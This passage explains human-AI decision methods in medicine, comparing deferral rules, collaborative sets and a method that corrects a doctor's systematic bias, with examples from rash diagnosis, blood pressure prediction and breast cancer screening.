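Deferral also does not protect the doctor's correct judgments. The best rule in the opening example assigns rash cases to the model. If the model's errors are unrelated to the doctor's, in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of these cases she would have been right and the model wrong. Noorani and colleagues contrast deferral with their collaborative sets, where the removal limit guards against such losses.

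But combining judgments requires a person to judge every case, which a hospital with too few doctors can't manage. It can also double-count what the person and the AI both know, so when their information largely overlaps, the more reliable of the two should decide alone. And if the doctor combines the judgments herself, she may give the AI's opinion too much weight, as people did in the Serengeti study.

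*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) proposes a method that learns to correct the expert's answer, whereas standard deferral uses it unchanged. Suppose a doctor predicts how far a drug will lower blood pressure, and her predictions are always about 5 points too high but otherwise accurate to within 1 point. Standard deferral would never consult her if the model is typically off by only 3 points. But subtracting 5 points from her predictions makes them more accurate than the model's. The system still consults her only when the expected improvement is worth her fee, so it gets some of the benefit of using both judgments without paying for hers in every case.

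In breast cancer screening, most scans are clear and trained readers are scarce, so calibrated uncertainty is better used to decide which scans to defer to a reader. A telehealth doctor talks to every patient anyway, so she can easily write down the diagnoses she suspects, and she often learns things from the conversation that the photograph doesn't show. Calibrated uncertainty is then better used to refine her list than to decide whether to ask her.
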